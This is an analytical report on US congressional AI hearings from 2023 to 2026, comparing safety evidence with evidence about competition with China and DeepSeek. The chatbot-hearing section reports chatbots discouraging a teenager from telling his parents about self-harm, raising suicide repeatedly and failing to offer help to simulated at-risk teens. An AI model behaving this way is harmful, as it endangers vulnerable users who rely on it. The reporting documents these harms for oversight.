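# Safety Evidence and Competitiveness Evidence in the 2025 Congressional AI Hearings

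## Congressional hearings and the evidence of AI risk they heard in 2023 and 2024

In a congressional hearing, a committee of the US House or Senate publicly questions invited witnesses to gather opinion on legislation, oversee federal agencies or investigate events. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The best-known AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 dealt with harms the technology might cause, including fraud, faked political speech, lost jobs, weapons built with its help and systems that escape human control. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download and run, and many later hearings turned to Chinese progress and American leadership.

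That turn could have affected the evidence in several ways. Findings about China may have displaced findings about harm. Witnesses may have kept citing the same findings about harm but recast them as facts about a foreign rival. Or findings about harm may have moved to other hearings. Telling these apart requires knowing how evidence gets into a hearing and what evidence committees heard before 2025.

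### How a hearing produces evidence

Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair, who comes from the majority party, then sends a formal letter stating the hearing's subject and purpose. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committees generally try to hear a range of views but may invite only witnesses with a particular point of view. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, a study by Ban, Park and You of 74,082 hearings held between 1960 and 2018, describes the chair as the gatekeeper who makes the final decision on who appears.

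The minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but it rarely invokes the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls it a "backstop", because the majority normally agrees to the minority's witnesses after some negotiation. The number varies by committee. The House Rules Committee's *Committee Hearings* (2011), a training sheet for members, mentions some committees that give the minority one seat per panel and others that give it a third of the seats. Even on its own day, the minority has to keep to the announced subject, and the majority judges what is relevant. A minority witness at a hearing on winning a race with China can therefore bring up safety findings only as a digression or as something that bears on the race.

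Witnesses file written testimony at least a day before a Senate hearing and often 24 to 48 hours before a House hearing. Staff use it to draft questions. At the hearing, each witness gives a short spoken summary, and members then take turns asking questions. House rules guarantee every member five minutes with each witness (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015), while Senate committees set their own limits.

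Most of the detail is therefore in the written statements, and a finding can enter the record without any member asking about it. The printed volume also includes letters, articles and answers to follow-up questions. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of a May 2023 hearing, one submission from an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, fills more than 1,200 pages. No rules of evidence screen this material. The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses, which guards against lying but doesn't keep out weak studies.

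Testimony varies with the kind of witness, though perhaps less than one might expect. Ban and colleagues counted words that tend to go with testable claims about policy in House transcripts from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. Government officials and researchers from universities and think tanks used the most, and private citizens and religious representatives the fewest. Officials used about 32 more of these words than citizens in an average testimony of some 1,900 words, and the method doesn't measure accuracy. The study also found that committees call more researchers and officials when they are exploring a subject without a bill in hand, and fewer officials when the other party holds the White House. The evidence in hearings can therefore shift because the invitations changed, even when there is no new research. This effect is hard to isolate in 2025 because Republicans took over the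 Senate majority, and with it the committee chairs, in January, the same month DeepSeek released R1.

### Safety, competitiveness and national-security evidence

Safety evidence consists of findings that AI systems, whatever company or country they come from, can cause harm through misuse, failure or loss of control. For example, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told senators in September 2024 that the company's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

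Competitiveness evidence consists of findings about which country leads in AI capability, cost, chips, energy, talent or adoption. A typical example is an estimate of the capability lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

National-security evidence consists of findings presented as bearing on a threat from a foreign state, whatever their original purpose. Saunders also provided an example of this. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he recalls long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal OpenAI's most advanced systems. Taken alone, this is an observation about careless company practice, but he used it to support a warning that foreign adversaries would want to steal such systems, which makes it national-security evidence.

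Testimony about "national security" can be either safety evidence or competitiveness evidence. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told senators that existing AI tools could already fill in, unreliably, some of the steps in making a biological weapon. He called the prospect a grave threat to national security. This is safety evidence under the definitions above, because the danger he described was that more people would be able to carry out an attack, with no particular state behind them, and it applied to his own company's models as much as anyone's. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) volume for that hearing also records him recommending, minutes later, that the United States secure its chip supply chain in order to keep its lead. Because a single witness can easily give both kinds of evidence in one short statement, sorting hearings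 by title or witnesses by employer will misclassify a good deal of it.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

The natural baseline for the 2025 hearings is the six hearings that the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held between May 2023 and September 2024. Democrats then controlled the Senate, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The two worked closely together and drafted a joint framework for regulating AI.

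| Date | Title | Witnesses | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Disinformation, impersonation, discrimination, job losses |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Biological weapons, loss of control, election manipulation |
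| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | Children's safety, fake content, jobs, national security |
| 10 January 2024 | The Future of Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) | Effects on news organisations |
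| April 2024 | Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) | Faked audio and video in campaigns |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) | Company safety practices, human-level AI, deepfakes |

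Blumenthal opened the series by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the sound, and ChatGPT had written the words. This evidence was hard to dispute because everyone in the room had just heard the software work. Several other harms raised at the hearings were equally concrete. In 2023 Blumenthal listed impersonation fraud and the harassment of women, and in 2024 he cited a survey in which teenagers reported classmates using AI to make fake sexual images.

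Other findings came from companies' tests of their own models, and senators had to rely on summaries of them. Amodei's study of biological misuse took six months and involved outside biosecurity experts, but his spoken statement included no scores or description of the method. He extrapolated from those results to make his more alarming claim, that models would supply all the missing steps within two or three years.

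The claims with the largest stakes rested mostly on expert judgement. Bengio and Russell, both prominent computer scientists, warned about systems that humans could no longer control. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reported how soon people inside the leading companies expected to build AI as capable as a human. These witnesses were well placed to judge, and Russell had researched the control problem for a decade, but even informed forecasts are not measurements. The safety evidence of 2023 and 2024 was uneven, and it would be unfair to hold the competitiveness evidence of 2025 to a stricter standard.

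The subcommittee was not a neutral collector of evidence. Blumenthal said at the first hearing that the series was meant to write the rules of AI, and by July he was proposing licences for high-risk development, independent testing and a new regulatory body. Witnesses who could describe harms were useful for that purpose. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a Tiber Creek Group summary of the September 2023 hearing, lists competition and intellectual property among the topics of a discussion that was mainly about accountability.

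### American leadership and China before 2025

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the whole series of six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines, usually about three, and grouped them into recurring themes to identify shared understandings of AI. Leach settled on three. Participants treated AI as a source of tremendous benefits, treated its development as inevitable, and expressed what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that carries the country's values and interests.

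The last of these matters most here, because Leach found industry representatives and senators invoking it frequently, well before anyone in Congress was talking about DeepSeek. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried at the first hearing that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. Hawley also mentioned China in his opening statement at that hearing, according to the printed record. Nvidia's Dally urged senators to weigh security controls against preserving the US lead. Gupta, who had come to talk about election deepfakes, warned against adopting the Chinese approach to regulation. Before 2025, then, the subcommittee pressing hardest for regulation was already familiar with the claim that America must stay ahead and with the use of China as an example to avoid.

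Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so "frequently" cannot be compared numerically with 2025. The analysis was designed to trace industry influence, drawing on theories of how powerful groups shape what others take to be their interests. Leach did not code findings about harm, so the study cannot be used to compare the amount of safety evidence with the amount of talk about China, even within these six hearings.

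Leach's witness figures are also inconsistent. The abstract describes participants as "overwhelmingly" representing the technology industry, and the text counts ten of sixteen as industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them have only a technology-industry label, and three more, including Marcus and Bengio, have a mixed label. Industry was the largest group, but it made up between about two-fifths and just over half of the witnesses in the appendix.

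At least one quotation also reads differently in context. Leach cites Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of AI nationalism, which Leach then links to hands-off policy. But at the July 2023 hearing, Klobuchar was calling for guardrails and complaining that the United States had been deferring to the rest of the world on technology rules. Blumenthal had similarly argued in May that safeguards would help the country lead. In July he even said that China seemed to agree that AI should not govern the use of nuclear weapons. So in 2023, both people who wanted regulation and people who feared it could appeal to American leadership.

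In the remarks that Leach quotes, Coons, Dally and Gupta make claims about rivalry but give no measurement of who was ahead or by how much, so the remarks are not competitiveness evidence. The study establishes fairly well that the argument from rivalry was already being made, but leaves open whether witnesses were backing it with findings.

Other committees had addressed competitiveness more directly. On 22 June 2023 the Republican-led House Science Committee held a hearing on advancing AI innovation "towards the national interest". *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the heads of two policy research institutes, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among the witnesses. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings after Altman's May appearance, on subjects that included global competition. Using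 the Judiciary series as the baseline therefore makes the earlier period look more uniformly concerned with risk than it was.

The May 2023 Judiciary hearing is often compared with a May 2025 hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), written by a witness at three of that year's hearings, makes this comparison and describes the earlier mood as "far more fear-based". This comparison also calls for caution, because R Street favours light regulation and the two hearings differ in committee, party in charge and year.

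### Key events of 2025

- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1. On the same day Donald Trump took office and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- **23 January:** Trump signed a new order that made American AI dominance the aim of federal policy.
- **11 February:** Vice President JD Vance gave a speech in Paris warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A Republican later entered the speech in the record of a House hearing, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* page.
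- **9 April:** The House Energy and Commerce Committee held the hearing printed as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), on energy, AI and American competitiveness.
- **8 May:** The Senate Commerce Committee held "Winning the AI Race", at which Altman and other executives asked for a light regulatory touch, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* reports.
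- **May:** House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill. This was an attempt at preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
- **June:** The Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **17 September:** A House Oversight subcommittee held the hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow*, on the future of AI.
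- **September:** A House Judiciary subcommittee held "AI at a Crossroads", on state AI laws and a national strategy.

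## Which AI hearings were held in 2025 and what evidence they invited

Republicans held both chambers of Congress in 2025, so Republican chairs chose the subjects of the AI hearings and most of the witnesses. A witness could also help set the subject. In *Opening Statement*, Brett Guthrie (2025), chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, traces the committee's 9 April hearing to a talk at the Library of Congress by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, about a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger. Guthrie recalls leaving the talk convinced that all of Congress should hear Schmidt.

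Axios (2025) reported that the hearing's purpose was to find out how Congress could help American AI companies beat the competition. Akin's *House E&C Convenes Hearing on the Future of AI Technology* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four witnesses: Schmidt, executives from the chipmaker Micron and the data company Scale AI, and a former deputy energy secretary. Their expertise covered chips, data and power. Schmidt told members that AI more intelligent than humans could appear within a decade, and Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) quotes him as concluding, "We need to get there first." In July 2023, Bengio and Russell had warned senators that humans might fail to control similar AI. A forecast of superhuman AI can support either a warning or a call to hurry, and a hearing about beating the competition was more likely to draw out the latter.

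The choice of committee also limits the evidence a hearing invites. The House Select Committee on China exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party's economic, technological and military progress. Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025), another law firm's review, notes that the committee makes recommendations but does not write legislation. Evidence that an American chatbot harms American children has no obvious place in the committee's hearings, but the Senate Judiciary Committee, which deals with courts and liability, can take such evidence without any reference to China.

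Three witnesses from Blumenthal's series testified again in May 2025, under different chairs who asked for different parts of what they knew. Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith appeared at "Winning the AI Race", where Altman, who had asked for regulation in 2023, argued against it. Helen Toner, a witness at the last of Blumenthal's hearings, testified to a House panel on trade secrets.

### The main hearings of 2025

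The questions in the last column paraphrase the committees' notices and the chairs' opening remarks, except the one for 2 December, which comes from the hearing's title.

| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses | Question posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | House Science, Research and Technology Subcommittee | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Gregory Allen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Julia Stoyanovich (New York University), Tim Fist (Institute for Progress) | How do DeepSeek's models affect American technological leadership, innovation and national security? |
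| 9 April | House Energy and Commerce | Converting Energy into Intelligence | Eric Schmidt (Special Competitive Studies Project), Manish Bhatia (Micron), Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), David Turk (former deputy energy secretary) | How can Congress help American AI companies beat the competition and get the energy they need? |
| 7 May | House Judiciary, Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, AI and the Internet | Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race | Benjamin Jensen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), John Villasenor (University of California, Los Angeles), Christopher Mohr (Software and Information Industry Association), Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Nicholas Anderson (Invictus) | How can the law protect AI trade secrets against pressure for disclosure and theft by rivals? |
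| 8 May | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | How can removing regulatory barriers speed innovation and secure American dominance? |
| 21 May | House Energy and Commerce, Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade Subcommittee | AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership | Sean Heather (US Chamber of Commerce), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst) | How can Congress support the industry's growth without losing the race to write global AI rules? |
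| 5 June | House Oversight | The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence | Yll Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Bhavin Shah (Moveworks), Linda Miller (TrackLight), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Bruce Schneier (Harvard University) | How can federal agencies adopt AI responsibly and cut costs? |
| 25 June | House Select Committee on China | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | How can America outpace authoritarian regimes in AI? |
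| 16 September | Senate Judiciary, Crime and Counterterrorism Subcommittee | Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots | Jane Doe, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine (parents), Robbie Torney (Common Sense Media), Mitch Prinstein (American Psychological Association) | What are chatbots doing to children, and how can Congress hold companies to account? |
| 17 September | House Oversight, Cybersecurity, Information Technology and Government Innovation Subcommittee | Shaping Tomorrow: The Future of Artificial Intelligence | Kinsey Fabrizio (Consumer Technology Association), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) | What is the current state of AI, and what futures are possible? |
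| 18 September | House Judiciary, Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, AI and the Internet | AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication? | David Bray (Stimson Center), Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Neil Richards (Washington University) | Should a national policy replace state AI laws? |
| 18 November | House Energy and Commerce, Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee | Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots | Marlynn Wei (psychiatrist), John Torous (Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center), Jennifer King (Stanford University) | What risks do chatbots pose, and how can users stay safe? |
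| 2 December | Senate Foreign Relations, East Asia, Pacific and International Cybersecurity Subcommittee | Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership | Gregory Allen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Tarun Chhabra (Anthropic), Chris Miller (Tufts University), James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting) | How should the United States counter China's challenge? |

Seven of the twelve titles mention China, DeepSeek or a contest for leadership, and two mention harm or risk. These are the hearings that bear most directly on safety or competitiveness, so they don't represent AI hearings in general. Congress held many others. Freshfields counted six significant ones in April alone, on subjects including data centres, schools and competition law. Members of a House education subcommittee worried about pupils' privacy and critical thinking, and the senior Democrat at a data-centre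 hearing raised civil liberties, copyright and the environment. Congress could hear evidence of harm in hearings on a particular industry, even though China was the year's main subject.

Among the twelve hearings, the wording of the notice often determined much of what evidence would be invited. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, promised to examine how removing regulatory barriers could accelerate innovation, but not whether it would or what the drawbacks might be. He picked the four executives to represent the infrastructure, hardware and software that AI depends on. All of them ran or helped to run companies with a stake in the answer, and none was invited to report failures.

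Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, raised technical standards that day. She said she would continue the theme of competitiveness, then asked each witness whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the development of standards. *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (Cantwell, 2025) records three answers of "Yes" and Altman's reply that the agency's help could be useful but was not needed. The exchange put four executives' opinions on the record but no findings about how any AI system behaves, which is about as much as a minority party can expect when the majority chooses the hearing's subject.

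At the 21 May hearing, most of the evidence of harm came in submitted documents rather than testimony. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican subcommittee chair, acknowledged that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but said that existing laws already protected consumers and that China was close behind. Three of the four witnesses came from a business lobby, the R Street Institute, and a venture capital firm. The fourth, Amba Kak, came from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies. *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's printed record of the hearing, also contains an Associated Press report on a lawsuit that blamed a chatbot for a teenager's suicide, a declaration on AI and children's safety, and a statement from Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children online. Submitted documents carry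 less weight than testimony, since members may never read them and cannot question them.

That lawsuit entered the congressional record in May. Four months later, a chair made chatbots the subject of a Senate hearing. Megan Garcia, the mother who had brought the lawsuit, testified in person, as did an official from Common Sense Media.

Two hearings in the same week of September invited such different witnesses that either transcript alone would give a false idea of expert opinion on state AI laws. On 16 September Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the chatbot panel whether anyone thought it a good idea to stop the states from regulating AI, and nobody did. On 18 September a House Judiciary subcommittee considered the same idea, and three of its four witnesses argued for federal preemption, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). (Akin dates both hearings to the following week, but the official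 transcripts give the 16th and 18th.) StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* reported that experts at the second hearing also warned against overriding state laws entirely.

Several of the parents sat in the audience on the 18th, and Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, named them in his opening statement. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he used their lawsuits to argue that a ban on state AI laws could also wipe out the judge-made law under which such families sue.

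### Why the agenda changed

A new Senate majority and a new president took office in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1, so comparing hearings from before and after that month cannot separate their effects. But the details of the hearings give some idea of what each contributed.

The new Republican majority explains the Senate hearings better than the House hearings. In the Senate, Cruz replaced Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee, and a Republican replaced Blumenthal as chair of the subcommittee. But Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, and nine of the twelve hearings above were held there. House Republicans were interested in competitiveness before DeepSeek released R1 and before the new administration took office, as the House Science Committee's June 2023 hearing shows.

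Trump signed his order on American AI dominance three days after DeepSeek released R1 and a few days before the model shook financial markets, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have prompted it. Executive orders do not bind congressional committees, but a chair from the president's party can cite their aims. Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearings of 7 May and 18 September, quoted Vice President Vance on keeping American AI the world's "gold standard" and entered the White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 into the record. On 18 September he told members that the administration needed Congress to legislate.

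DeepSeek's influence is easiest to see among Democrats, who had little reason to adopt the administration's priorities. In her opening statement at the 8 April hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had alerted many Americans to the threat to their country's lead, and that the committee had already understood this threat in the previous Congress (Lofgren, 2025, *DeepSeek*). Her colleague Haley Stevens was more guarded, repeating the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, but qualifying it (Stevens, 2025, *DeepSeek*).

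At the House Judiciary Committee's 7 May hearing on trade secrets, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), Issa and Johnson both brought up DeepSeek in their opening statements. Issa described China as "neck to neck" with the United States on a third of the investment, and warned that mandatory disclosure would hand secrets to adversaries. Johnson agreed that American companies should innovate faster, but called it a "false choice" that they could succeed only by being irresponsible, and asked for minimum cybersecurity standards. DeepSeek seems to have made Chinese progress a subject that both parties wanted to discuss, but the view that regulation was the main obstacle to responding came from the White House, the Republican chairs and some of the witnesses they invited.

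Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the new mood a "vibe shift". In an analysis comparing the Senate hearings of May 2023 and May 2025, he observes that the race with China had become Congress's dominant concern in AI, that how to handle state regulation had become a major point of dispute, and that members were paying somewhat more attention to the benefits of AI, though worries about misuse persisted. He attributes part of the change in the executives' message to the White House, whose friendlier tone, he thinks, probably encouraged developers to change their approach to policy.

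Thierer himself filled four of the 48 witness seats in the table. A companion article from the R Street Institute describes his testimony on 8 April, 21 May and 5 June, and he appeared again on 18 September. He was also an advocate. On 8 April he proposed an eight-part programme for beating China that included a federal override of state AI laws or a moratorium on them, and on 21 May he argued for the moratorium again. His description of what the hearings were about agrees with the committees' own notices, so there is little reason to doubt it. His explanation for the change, that Congress had outgrown an earlier fear of AI, deserves more caution because it suited his case. He was also writing in mid-2025, before either of the year's main hearings on chatbots.

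### Chatbots and children

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican in Blumenthal's series, now chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, and Blumenthal sat on it. On 16 September they took part in what Tech Policy Press called the first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that a few days earlier the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Earlier that month, members of both parties had also raised concerns about the risk chatbots pose to young people's mental health at a House hearing on AI in health care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

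The official transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) opens with sworn testimony from three parents. Garcia's son Sewell was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities. Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16 when he died in April 2025, after about six months of using ChatGPT. A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said that her teenage son began harming himself after using Character.AI and was now living in a treatment centre under constant supervision. All three parents had sued the companies involved.

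The parents also had written records of the conversations, while the 2023 witnesses had no such records for the harms they predicted. Hawley displayed messages from Doe's case on posters, including some in which a chatbot discouraged the boy from telling his parents about his injuries. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Garcia said that Character.AI's owner had refused to let her see her son's last messages, claiming they were trade secrets.

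Such records are good evidence of what a system wrote but weaker evidence of what caused a death or an illness. Doe said her son had never harmed himself before and that his first injuries dated from the time of the messages. The timing fits her explanation but doesn't rule out others. The excerpts also came from families with ongoing lawsuits, and the companies were not there to add context. Hawley said he had invited them and had asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg directly. Klobuchar pointed out that, according to Raine's written statement, ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, so the product had a safeguard, but the conversations continued.

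Three cases cannot show how often chatbots respond in this way, but Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave senators some evidence of the frequency. Working with Stanford Medicine, his group used test accounts posing as teenagers to describe eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal plans to several chatbots. With Meta's assistant, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help, even when the prompts referred plainly to suicide. The assistant also raised the subject again unprompted in later conversations, a result that Torney said *The Washington Post* had independently confirmed. He did not tell senators how many conversations the one-in-five figure was based on.

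Companies can object that such tests are artificial. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out a Meta spokesman's reply to an earlier newspaper investigation of sexual conversations with minors. In it, the spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured" that it was hypothetical. The objection has some force against any test account, because a researcher looking for failures will push harder than most users. The parents' records partly answer it, since real teenagers had conversations much like those in the tests. However, neither the records nor the tests give the rate of harm among ordinary users. Better measurement also faces a legal obstacle, since Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, told Senator Coons after the hearing that the platforms' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for independent safety testers.

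The survey figures that senators repeated most were also Torney's. He said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that 37 per cent of parents knew their children were using AI. Senator Katie Britt combined the two, saying that three in four children used "this" while only 37 per cent of parents were aware. But the first figure counts teenagers who have ever used a companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, while the second counts parents who know their children use AI of any kind, including for homework help. The figures suggest that parents know less than they might, but they do not show how many are unaware of a child's AI companion.

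Evidence from inside the companies reached the hearing largely through senators. Klobuchar described internal Meta policies that had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Senators of both parties had written to the company about the policies in August. Hawley recalled that two Meta whistleblowers had testified from the same seats a week earlier that the company suppressed studies showing harm to children. If Klobuchar's description is accurate, the policies are among the most telling evidence of the day, because they concern what Meta chose to permit and not only how its product failed.

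Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist representing the American Psychological Association, explained why adolescents may be especially vulnerable, citing well-established research on their sensitivity to social feedback and the lifelong importance of their friendships. Applying these findings to chatbots is an inference, and when Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein said that far more research was needed because AI had "just started".

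Hawley and his colleagues were gathering evidence for legislation, as Blumenthal had been in 2023. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used his opening statement to describe a bill that would let victims sue AI companies. This legislative purpose is a reason to treat the testimony as carefully as that of executives who want lighter rules, though the records of the conversations are no less real. Raine also responded to the argument about national leadership, saying he knew that America wanted to lead in AI but asking whether it needed AI companions for young people at all.

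The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had also held the May hearing on regulation and American leadership, examined chatbots at a hearing on 18 November. A memo by the majority's staff, *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025), gives the hearing's title as "Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots". The committee's announcement, *Chairmen Guthrie and Joyce Announce Oversight and Investigations Hearing* (2025), said the hearing would examine the risks and safeguards, especially for children and teenagers, and also mentioned continuing to promote innovation and global leadership. John Joyce, the Republican who chaired the hearing, afterwards called it a "balanced, frank conversation" about benefits and harms.

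This time the witnesses were two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher, who gave clinical and legal analysis instead of family testimony. King (2025) pointed out in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* that the federal medical privacy law does not cover general-purpose chatbots, although people increasingly use them for health questions and emotional support. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Frank Pallone (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, cited OpenAI's count of more than 400 million weekly ChatGPT users, which shows how many people might be exposed but not how many are harmed. LaCasse, in *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues*, describes members taking turns to speak about users who had developed psychosis or died by suicide.

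Both hearings dealt with harm to people using products already on sale. Neither was about biological weapons or loss of control, which Amodei, Bengio and Russell had discussed in 2023. Evidence about the most capable models came instead from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, at the House Oversight subcommittee's hearing on 17 September. Nancy Mace, the chair, opened that hearing by comparing AI with the earlier races in space and nuclear technology. The House Oversight Committee listed only one of the three witnesses, Nicol Turner Lee, as the minority's.

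Hammond cited METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. He said that length had doubled every four to seven months for six years and had reached two hours and 17 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds about half the time, so a user could not rely on the model for every task of that length. Hammond used this and other evidence to argue that AI might soon speed up its own development, and he asked the government to monitor frontier models in real time as a matter of national security. His evidence concerned American models and could have been presented at a safety hearing in 2023, though his request was better suited to a hearing about a race.

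### Hearings in 2026

Hearings on Chinese AI continued in March 2026, when a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard from Scale AI, Boston Dynamics, a trade association for drone and robot makers, and a China specialist about the risks of Chinese AI and robots. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026) quotes Representative Vince Fong on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and on DeepSeek's censorship of its answers. The Select Committee on China held another AI hearing that year. Carson, a Democrat who helped open it, recalled the committee's June 2025 session and said the stakes of the competition could not be higher.

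Concern about the most capable American models returned on 16 April 2026 at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that members of both parties worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could apparently break through cybersecurity defences. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, doubted that AI would kill anyone in the room but urged the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall, who had testified in June 2025, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security.

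This was safety evidence in the older sense, because the danger came from an American company's own model. It was also thin, since much of it was Anthropic's account of its own product and a roundtable is less formal than a hearing. A fuller examination seems to have followed. The news aggregator Feedbagel carried a notice of a House subcommittee hearing on 4 June about how frontier models affect cybersecurity, with Google, another developer of such models, among the witnesses. The notice gives no year, though the subject fits 2026 better than 2025. If the hearing was in 2026, frontier models had by then become a hearing subject in their own right.

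## DeepSeek's performance and cost claims and how witnesses used them

Much of the competitiveness evidence that committees heard in 2025 goes back to two DeepSeek models and one cost figure. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, both as open-weight (freely downloadable) models. V3 is a general-purpose language model, while R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base version further, rewarding correct answers.

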